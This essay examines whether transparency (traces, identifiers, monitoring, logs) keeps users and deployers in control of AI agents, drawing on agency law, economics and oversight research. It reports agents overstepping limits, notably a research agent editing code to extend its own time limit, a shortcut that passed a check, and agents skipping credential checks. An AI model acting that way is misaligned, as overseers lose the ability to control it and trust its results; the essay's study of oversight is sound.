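# Transparency as a means of keeping principals in control of AI agents

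## How work is delegated to AI agents

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little step-by-step instruction. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can search a mailbox, run a program, fill in a web form or make a payment, then use the results to continue the task. The people and organisations it acts for are called its principals, a term from economics and law.

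Principals delegate work to agents to avoid doing it themselves, and often they do not watch it being done. A common proposal for keeping principals in charge is transparency, the degree to which they can find out what an agent is doing, what it has done and why. Control is the power to make the agent's conduct and its results follow the principal's decisions. Whether transparency gives principals control depends first on what they give up when they delegate a task.

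### From a goal to a series of tool calls

A present-day AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model needs other software to take an action such as deleting an email. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), a primer on supervising agents that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent as a model joined to an action layer. The model turns the user's goal into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan through tools, memory and outside services. Engineers call the software that connects these parts scaffolding. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines scaffolding as any method that structures the calls to an AI system so that it can pursue goals.

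The scaffolding runs a loop, which starts by giving the model a text that contains the goal, the standing instructions from whoever runs the agent, and a description of each available tool. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as run a search or make a payment. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on time or money. The trace is the step-by-step record of the inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results.

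Suppose a user types "clear my inbox of newsletters". *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LifeVal, OpenAI's test of everyday agent work, includes a similar task, unsubscribing from email lists. A run might go like this.

| Step | What the trace records | What the agent settled without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search for every message that contains the word "unsubscribe" | That this word marks a newsletter |
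| 2 | A result: 640 messages from 85 senders | That sender and subject line are enough to go by |
| 3 | Reasoning text that sorts the senders into two groups | That a school bulletin is a newsletter and a bank's monthly notice is not |
| 4 | A request to delete 590 messages | That "clear" means delete, not archive |
| 5 | Visits to 71 unsubscribe pages | That the user wants no such mail in future |
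| 6 | A closing message: the inbox is free of newsletters | Which of these choices to mention |

The user's instruction was five words long, and the agent decided everything else. None of its choices is absurd, and the same agent might choose differently on another day. But a parent who stops receiving the school bulletin as a result did not ask for that, and may not find out for weeks. Passi and Singh make the general point that users of agents delegate discretion as well as action, so the agent also judges how the job should be done.

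Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. When the agent turns the goal into a plan, it may misread the user's intent or assume something false, as with the school bulletin. When it turns the plan into actions, it may lose track of context, mishandle an unusual case or have trouble with a tool. For example, if the mail service returned only the first hundred messages and the agent took them for the whole inbox, a sound plan would fail in execution, and the closing message would read the same.

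A good result does not prove that the gap is closed. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plentiful data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the researchers' tolerance and passed the test. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

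### Who the principals are

An agent usually has more than one principal. The user gives it instructions. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users or staff. The developer built it, and Chan and colleagues use the term for both the people who trained the model and those who wrote the scaffolding. One company can fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI develops and deploys the agents in ChatGPT, while Microsoft has deployed OpenAI's models in its own products.

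These parties see different amounts of a run. According to Chan and colleagues, the deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs. In principle it can also see all of the agent's inputs, though it may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy. A user sees what the deployer's interface displays. In the inbox example, that might be only the closing message, while the full trace sits on the deployer's servers.

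An agent's users and the companies behind it also want different things. Kolt (2025) observes in the law review article *Governing AI Agents* that companies which have spent heavily on agents may expect them to serve the companies' commercial interests too. An agent might use a customer's confidential information to produce personalised marketing or train new models, though the customer requested neither. Smaller differences are common. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began to route the tasks of Dots, its personal agents in ChatGPT, to various models that need less computing power than its top model of the time. The user cares about the result, but the company also has to consider the cost.

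This situation already arises in law, where two or more parties who appoint one agent for the same matter are called coprincipals. One legal remedy is to get everyone's consent, but Kolt considers that impractical for an AI system whose principals may number in the millions. A claim that an agent is "under its principal's control" is incomplete unless it specifies which principal, because a deployer may have firm control over an agent while the user has hardly any.

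### The principal-agent problem

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, an agent acting for a principal has information that the principal lacks, and may not act as the principal would wish. Part of this information gap exists before the work begins, because a job candidate knows more about their own weaknesses than the employer does. Part of it remains afterwards, because the employer cannot easily tell whether the employee did the work well. Close supervision costs money, simple measures of performance are misleading, and a principal who checks everything loses much of the benefit of delegating. Checking is even harder when the agent has skills that the principal lacks, which is often why the principal hired the agent.

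Kolt uses this theory and the common law of agency to analyse AI agents, although American law does not currently treat computer programs as agents. Much of the theory still applies. Someone who gives a general-purpose AI assistant a specialised task cannot be sure beforehand how well it will do, and may not be able to judge its work afterwards. Instructions to AI agents also leave gaps, as instructions to human agents do. Kolt's example is an agent given $100,000 to invest and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The order does not specify the platform, the customers or the permissible ways of selling to them. Honest dealing is harder to measure than profit, so an agent could make the money while neglecting to deal honestly.

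The law fills such gaps for human agents by imposing duties. For example, under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the American rules, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have. Kolt thinks a similar duty for AI agents sounds reasonable but is hard to define, because researchers have not settled how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that accurately.

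Human and AI agents can also pass work on to others. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the agent and principal cannot communicate. An AI agent can call up copies of itself quickly and cheaply, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had done so. Each copy is another place where the work can go wrong, and stopping the work may require stopping the copies too.

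Employers steer people with pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. These incentives have little effect on AI agents because, as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it in a passage Kolt quotes, "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers might be able to build agents that do, but Kolt advises against it. An agent with its own money to look after would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent, and an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Penalties can still apply to the companies behind an agent, but this pressure is slower and less direct.

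Kolt adds that human agents typically cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it through incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates company policy in response to an unfamiliar question. This contrast is too simple, because a capable AI agent can also work against the limits it is given. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded its makers' time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. The agent was capable enough to find the rule that constrained it, and whether it had a motive hardly matters to a principal whose limit was not respected. Kolt does acknowledge limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue goals of their own.

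AI agents also differ from human workers in speed and number. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is over, and Kolt reads this as an early statement of the problem. A company can also copy a trained agent any number of times. Chan and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model may share the same weaknesses, so a fault, unlike one clerk's carelessness, can appear wherever the model is in use.

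Software can automatically log every step an AI agent takes, and developers can read the reasoning text that a model writes on its way to an action. Employers have no comparable record of how their staff work. Kolt considers the actions of AI agents arguably more transparent and legible than those of human agents, at least on some level. The case for controlling agents through transparency starts from this advantage that principals of AI agents have over employers.

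### How long agents now work alone

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. The figure usually cited is for a 50% success rate. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

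A horizon of 27 hours means that a principal can hand over a task that would take an expert 27 hours, or more than three working days, and get a correct result about half the time. The agent itself may finish much sooner. Because about half of the results are wrong, the principal still needs some way to tell what happened.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data that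 OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Agents are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for delegation because a principal who sets a loosely worded goal leaves the agent to use its own judgement. An agent may be much better at deleting 590 messages than at deciding which ones to delete.

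Consumer versions are also spreading. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers who pay $100 a month, and on 2 December opened them to those who pay $20 and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Forlini writes that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can also sign in to websites through a password manager.

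Dots go further than the inbox example because the user doesn't have to set each task. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before anyone asks. A dot might notice that the price of a recently bought television has dropped, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. By the time the user decides, the agent has already chosen what to look for, which records to read and what to propose. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations.

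## What transparency and control mean, and the argument from one to the other

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh quote the announcement, which gives two reasons for this promise: the agent asks permission before consequential actions, and the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop it at any point. Both reasons concern what the user can do to the agent, while transparency is supposed to help the user notice that something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* lists keeping humans in control and maintaining transparency as two of its five principles.

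### Transparency and its near relations

Transparency requires information about the particular run, such as which emails the agent deleted, and about the agent in general, such as how many messages its mail tool can return at once. Passi and Singh borrow a definition that stresses general information, the kind that lets people form an appropriate understanding of a system's capabilities and limits, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. A trace of the run may be of little use without this general information. If the mail tool returned only the first hundred messages, the trace would show a search with a hundred results, and only a reader who knew the tool's limit would realize that messages might be missing.

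Visibility is the part of transparency that concerns which agents are acting, what they do and for whom. Chan and colleagues use the word for information about where, why and how people use AI agents, and who uses them. They prefer "visibility" to "transparency" only because they think regulators use it somewhat more. They distinguish both from explainability, which is whether someone can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. A company might know that forty agents are working under its accounts, which staff they work for and which invoices they handle, but not know why one of them paid the same invoice twice.

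Accountability means that one party has to answer to another. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote a definition of it as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. Good records make this obligation easier to meet but don't create it. A person can be accountable for something they could neither see nor stop. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents may become "moral crumple zones", a phrase from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for people better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

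### The right to decide and the power to decide well

Control is the power to make an agent follow its principal's decisions, and it has a close counterpart in engineering. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes control as managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through a feedback loop, and divides research on it into monitoring and intervention. A thermostat monitors the temperature and intervenes by switching the heating on or off. But a thermostat has its own thermometer, whereas the principal of an AI agent often has to base decisions on information that the agent has selected.

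Economists have studied this situation in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

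Their model has a principal and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects, which all look alike at first. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and a higher *E* costs her more time and effort. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of *B*. The subordinate's favourite would bring her *αB* on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If she keeps the formal authority, her expected payoff is

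*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of learning.

The first term covers the cases in which the principal knows the projects and picks the one she wants. The second covers those in which only the subordinate knows the projects and she approves his proposal. Her approval is reasonable, because if she overruled him without knowing the projects, she would probably pick something worse. In these cases the subordinate has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

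Suppose a manager properly investigates one proposal in ten, and her agent is always informed. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, she gets 0.1*B* + 0.9*αB*. If their interests agree closely, with *α* at 0.95, this is about 96 per cent of the best possible result. If *α* is 0.5, it is 55 per cent. She approves every project in both cases, so we can't tell from a complete set of approvals how much control she has.

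In this model, transparency makes proposals easier to learn about. A clear trace should let the manager investigate more of them for the same effort, and so recover some real authority. Aghion and Tirole also describe pressures that reduce the manager's real authority, including overload and urgency. They mention outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they get involved only after it is finished.

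Two features of the model fit AI agents less well. In the model, close supervision discourages a human subordinate from looking for good projects because the principal may overrule him, but it is unclear whether AI agents lose initiative in any comparable way. The model also assumes that the principal's knowledge is perfect whenever she has any, so it cannot represent a principal who studies a trace carefully and comes away with a false belief.

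The basic distinction still carries over, though. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. A personal agent that asks its user to approve a refund request has already decided which purchases to check and which shop to approach. Under the test in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), such an approval has substance only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise the approval may become a formality.

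### Control without deciding each action

Formal and real authority apply to single decisions, but an agent may make hundreds in a run, and nobody could rule on each one without redoing most of the work. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer an account of control that does not require a person to rule on every decision. They wrote it for the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over the use of force but had no detailed theory of what that meant. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to be in control.

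The account sets two necessary conditions. One, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so in circumstances that could have arisen as well as those that did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The agent that let one fruit fly stand for the whole group had the same defect.

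Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition isn't met if one person understands the system and another accepts the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Something similar can happen when the developer of an AI agent knows how often it misreads instructions but the user who will bear the consequences does not.

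On this account, the person in control can be far from the action in time and space. If a self-driving car cannot safely deal with cyclists, a city can keep it under control by giving such cars separate lanes. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic engineering control theory stresses the causal link between a controller and a system, while this account puts more weight on how much the system's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons and goals.

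The account leaves open whose reasons the system has to track, which is a problem for a principal because the reasons of designers, programmers and legislators all count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can pursue bad goals while under meaningful human control. An agent that quietly served its deployer's sales targets at the user's expense could therefore satisfy both conditions, even though the user had no control over it. The concept also remains relatively vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

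### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the person who does the overseeing. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that someone is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, and which interventions exist and what they would do.
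- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles may lack this if the job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A personnel manager whose job is to invite the strongest candidates, and who must also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them, may have reason to leave the ranking alone.

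Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting, so the "if and only if" in their account of effective oversight is less strict than it sounds.

Sterz and colleagues suggest transparency as one way to improve epistemic access. In their review of design features that help an overseer, they say that log files and explanations improve only epistemic access, and that causal power comes from stop buttons, manual override and similar options.

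### The argument in six premises

The argument from transparency to control can now be set out in full. People who make it rarely state every step.

1. A record of the agent's activity exists.
2. The record is true and complete.
3. The principal understands it.
4. The principal understands it in time to act.
5. The principal has the authority and the means to intervene.
6. Intervening changes the outcome.

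Therefore, the principal is in control.

Transparency supplies at most the first three premises and part of the fourth, and it does so only if the system's record is accurate and its principals can follow it. Many systems that their makers call transparent only have logs. Premise 4 depends partly on the display, since a live view gives a principal more time than a report the next morning. It also depends on how fast the agent works and how many other agents the principal is watching, which a better record doesn't change.

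Premises 5 and 6 are about power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a similar distinction between whether overseers are able to act and whether an intervention is available that would address the risk in the situation at hand. Being able to act takes authority, skill and willingness, among other things. If an employee has full permission to stop an agent and presses the button at once, but the agent has already sent the confidential file, premise 5 is true and premise 6 is false.

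The premises are close to the four components of oversight that Passi and Singh propose. Knowledge is an adequate grasp of what the agent can do and where it fails, and observation is a sufficient view of its actions and intermediate steps. Control, which is narrower here than the overall power defined above, is directing how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools or requiring confirmation for some actions. Intervention is pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent in time.

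| Premise | Component in Passi and Singh | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Can transparency supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A record exists | Observation | Epistemic access | Yes |
| 2. It is true and complete | Observation, by implication | Epistemic access | Yes, if someone can verify it |
| 3. The principal understands it | Knowledge and observation | Epistemic access | Yes, if the principal can follow it |
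| 4. In time | Intervention | Epistemic access and causal power | In part |
| 5. Authority and means | Control and intervention | Causal power | No |
| 6. Intervening works | Intervention | Causal power | No |

The six premises separate some things that Passi and Singh's components combine, such as whether a record exists and whether it is true. They omit self-control and fitting intentions, because the argument assumes that a principal who can intervene will do so. That assumption is reasonable for someone looking after their own inbox, but less safe when the principal is a company and the person overseeing the agent is an employee with other work to finish.

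The argument needs every premise to hold, so small weaknesses add up. If each of the six premises held in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 53 per cent. Perfect transparency would make the first three certain and raise that figure to about 73 per cent. If interventions never worked, the figure would be zero, however good the record was.

In practice the premises are not independent. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns how knowledgeable people felt, not how much they knew, but it suggests that taking away an overseer's power may also weaken their understanding of the situation.

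### A passenger with no brake and an owner with no view

A passenger in a hypothetical driverless car with glass walls can see the road, the speed and the planned route, and a screen gives an accurate reason for each turn. She understands all of it, but the car has no brake, no steering wheel and no way to call anyone. When it heads for a flooded road, she knows the trip will end badly. Premises 1 to 4 are true, but premise 5 is false, and she has no control over the trip. Sterz and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they deny that a "mere observer" can be effective.

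A defender of transparency could fairly answer that the passenger can take a different car tomorrow, since information can give control over later decisions to delegate even when it gives none over the present one. But this control depends on her being able to refuse the next ride, a power she lacked in the car. It also requires that she survives the flood and that another car is available.

Suppose an owner lets an agent shop for his business. Before it starts, he puts 50 dollars on a prepaid card, which is the agent's only way to pay. He sees nothing the agent does, not even its orders. He knows nothing described in premises 1 to 4, and he cannot intervene. But he decided that he would lose no more than 50 dollars, and that limit will hold whatever the agent does.

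The card gives the owner real but limited control. He does not control what the agent buys or whether the purchases are any good. Nor does the card prevent harms that involve no payment, such as an insulting message to a supplier or the disclosure of a customer's address. The owner is not entirely ignorant, since he must know that the card company will refuse a payment above the balance, but he can know this about the card without any transparency about the agent.

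The card works like the separate traffic lanes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that a principal might bring a subordinate's choices closer to her interests by enforcing rules that restrict what he can do. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action, and proposes giving AI agents "delegation envelopes", the sets of actions they may take alone. An agent must ask at the edge of its envelope, and outside it must refer the matter to someone or abstain. When it is uncertain whether an action falls inside the envelope, the required probability that it does is higher for more serious actions.

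The passenger's case therefore shows that transparency is not enough for control. The owner's case shows that some control is possible without transparency, but neither case shows that transparency is useless.

### The critique of the transparency ideal and the reply to it

The argument that transparency leads to control is older than AI agents. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) traces the ideal of transparency from the Enlightenment to present-day calls to open the "black box" of algorithms. The common reasoning behind the ideal is that observation produces insight, and insight produces the knowledge required to govern a system. The paper describes ten limitations of the ideal, several of which challenge a specific premise of this reasoning.

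Ananny and Crawford's criticisms weaken premise 3 the most. An organisation that has to share its records can hide the important pages among hundreds of reams of printouts. Even when nothing is hidden, people may see inside a system and not understand its behaviour. The engineers of image recognition systems had total access to their own designs but could not say exactly where some errors came from. Ananny and Crawford also question premise 4, because a system that keeps changing may no longer match its record. Their point that transparency can be disconnected from power concerns premises 5 and 6. If corrupt practices continue after everyone has learned of them, the main effect of transparency may be cynicism.

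Ananny and Crawford's critique is conceptual and historical, and it does not measure how often transparency fails. Much of it concerns outsiders, such as citizens or journalists, who hope that exposure will force a powerful company to change. A deployer that runs its own agents is in a stronger position because it can switch them off. The critique applies more strongly to an individual user, who may be almost as dependent on the company as the citizen is. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system of people, software and institutions, not only one component. For an AI agent, that would mean examining the tools, the deployer's settings and the user's instructions along with the model.

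The best defence of transparency is that the other controls work badly without it. A user who has a pause button but no clear account of the agent's actions has to guess when to press it. Similarly, a driver with a good brake and a painted-over windscreen is not much better off than the passenger. Passi and Singh think that agent products more often err towards offering controls without enough transparency. In the systems they observed, builders emphasised intervention, and at times control, over knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt takes less work to build than a clear account of the agent's actions.

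Limits depend on information too. The owner chose 50 dollars without knowing what the agent usually spends. If a part that the business needs costs 60, the card will block the purchase, and he will notice only that the part never arrives. If the limit applies to each order and not to the total, 200 orders could cost him 10,000 dollars. He also can't discover that the serious risk was to the customers' addresses, not the money. Anyone who writes a delegation envelope has the same difficulty, because they must judge which actions are serious and how likely the agent is to misjudge its own permissions.

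Finally, a limit may fail, as Sakana AI found when its research agent tried to extend its own time limit. Someone who looked only at the finished experiments would have had little reason to suspect this. A principal who never checks whether a limit works is relying on whoever built it.

Chan and colleagues make a broader version of this case. They point out that people who delegate to other people or institutions have long relied on ways of seeing what those agents do, and they consider such measures necessary for governing agents, despite the cost and the risk to privacy. Employers review performance, shareholders receive audited accounts, and citizens can request government records. These examples support the reply, but in each one the people who can get the information also have some power over the agent. Employers can dismiss staff, shareholders can sometimes remove the management, and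 citizens can vote.

The reply therefore establishes that principals need transparency to use their other powers well, which is weaker than the claim that transparency puts them in control. How much transparency they need will vary. The owner could learn a good deal from a monthly card statement, which lists what the agent paid and to whom. The statement arrives late and doesn't include the agent's reasons, but the card company wrote it, so the owner doesn't have to take the agent's word.

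## What principals can see of an agent's activity

An agent can't work unless its scaffolding assembles the text of each run, so some record of its activity nearly always exists briefly. Premise 1 also requires that someone keep the record and that it reach the principal. In 2024 Chan and colleagues assessed three measures that would help: identifiers that show which agent is acting, monitoring while it acts, and logs to consult afterwards. They thought the harms needed more study, so they did not call for immediate adoption. Parts of all three measures now exist in commercial products.

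### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a mark attached to an agent's output to show that an AI agent produced it. It could be a watermark on a picture, or a line in the header of a web request, the block of technical details sent with every such request. The deployer adds the mark, and the websites and other services that deal with the agent read it. The mark may show only that some AI agent is involved, or it may identify one running copy.

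Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" to an agent's identifier. The card could list safety test results for the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, the goal its user gave it, and the people and companies responsible for it. If members of the public report an agent that is running a financial scam, and its payments carry an identifier, a regulator can look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

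Most of these benefits go to outsiders. Someone with a single agent already knows which agent she started. Identifiers matter more to a principal with many agents. If forty of them share one password for the accounts system, its log cannot show which one paid an invoice twice. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. An agent that signs in this way can pass as its user, and the website's log will then show that the user acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever operates it. Many organisations do not yet do this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures, apparently from a vendor's survey, showing that 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys.

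Even a perfect identifier doesn't show how an agent will behave. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the most mature technology, a framework called SPIFFE, identifies a running program. It can prove that a connection comes from a trusted program. But if a malicious web page inserts new instructions into the text that an agent reads, the agent's credentials stay the same even if its behavior changes.

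### Standards for agent identity

OpenAI signs each of ChatGPT Agent's web requests with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which websites can use to check that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 agents and found no other whose requests were signed this way at the end of 2025. The signature does not prove that the user wanted the request.

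Authority is harder to track when one agent passes work to another. OAuth 2.0, a standard for letting software use someone's account without their password, works well when a user authorises one agent. Each further handover should narrow the permissions, so that no sub-agent can do more than the user allowed. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of handovers. One proposed protocol, *AIP* (2026), would at least give an identity to a sub-agent that exists for a single task.

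There are many proposals. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) wrote a guide to them after finding that two independent proposals were both named AAuth. In April 2026, a broader draft, AIMS, was an individual submission with unwritten security sections. By December, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, had taken it up. Companies that sell agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, "each under its own schema", according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). The US government also has no unified system across its agencies, as an intelligence official acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

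NIST is planning a practical guide, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the project in a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The project begins with agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Online shops have to deal with those external agents, and NIST says that such businesses may struggle to tell them from human customers.

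Standards also help only if agents follow them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which AI agents could check each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip the check. This is a good reason to have ordinary software enforce identity checks rather than leave them to a language model.

### Real-time monitoring

In real-time monitoring, a program examines an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything that breaks a rule. The deployer is well placed to do this because it runs the agent. A website or other service can also monitor the requests the agent sends it. Neither has to store the activity it monitors.

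Chan and colleagues think monitoring works best for detecting breaches of clear rules, such as when an agent exceeds its usage cap, calls a tool without permission, or leaks sensitive information. A monitor that covers many agents can also detect patterns that no single run would reveal, such as several sellers' agents raising prices in step. The deployer can then pause the activity until the user approves it, as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Some vendors now sell tools for this kind of supervision. In *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, Jadhav (2026) reports that Nvidia's platform combines software controls on running agents with optional monitoring in hardware.

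Even a monitor that keeps up with the agent misses harm that nobody can recognise at the time. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. Each hiring decision may look reasonable, and a bias may show up only when someone compares hundreds of them. The user may also learn nothing from monitoring, because the alerts go to whoever runs the monitor.

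### Activity logs

Activity logs store some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs, so people can work out later what happened. A deployer's log can hold the whole trace and any changes to the agent's memory, which helps explain how the agent arrived at an action. A service's log better shows the agent's effects on that service, such as which records it changed.

The company with the hiring agent would need logs that go back years. If it replaced that agent with another that did the same job, it might also need to combine their logs. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more to store and analyse, and they expose more about the people involved.

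A log leaves out whatever its keeper chose not to record, and its entries may be wrong. Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", so NIST considered the question unsettled in February 2026. NIST's project would also link each logged action to the identity of the agent that took it.

Some agents have no deployer, because people can download a model and run it on their own computers. Chan and colleagues treat this as a gap, since regulators then have no company to ask for the logs. For the user it can be an advantage, because the full trace is on her own machine.

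### One trip and six partial records

Suppose Ana asks a travel company's agent to book a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel for under 900 euros. She adds that her dates may change. The travel company is the deployer, and its agent runs on another company's model. The agent books a flight for 480 euros on an airline's website. It hands the hotel search to a hotel specialist's sub-agent with the message "Lisbon, 3 nights, under 400 euros". The sub-agent books a non-refundable room for 390 euros on the hotel's website. Ana gets a message that her trip is ready and cost 870 euros.

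| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, the user | Her request, the closing message and two confirmation emails | The message to the sub-agent, and the rooms that the sub-agent rejected |
| Travel company, the deployer | Ana's request, the main agent's trace, and the sub-agent's final answer | How the sub-agent searched and chose |
| Hotel specialist, which runs the sub-agent | The main agent's message and the sub-agent's trace | Ana's remark about her dates, and the flight |
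| Airline's website | The flight search, the passenger's details and the payment | Ana's instructions, and the hotel |
| Hotel's website | The room search, the guest's details and the payment | Ana's instructions, the flight, and perhaps the fact that an agent made the booking |
| Model's developer | The text that the travel company sends to the model | The sub-agent's run, if it uses another company's model |

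A week later Ana's dates change and she loses the 390 euros. Her confirmation email lists the room as non-refundable but doesn't include the reason for the choice. The travel company can find out from its log that its agent never passed on her remark about the dates, and the hotel specialist can find out from its own log that its sub-agent rejected a refundable room at 395 euros to save five euros, which was sensible given what it had been told. Neither company can explain the whole mistake from its own log.

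If the travel company ran the sub-agent itself, one log would cover both halves and the mistake would be easy to find. That log still wouldn't show what happened at the websites, such as what the hotel did with Ana's passport number. Ana would also still see only what the travel company chose to show her.

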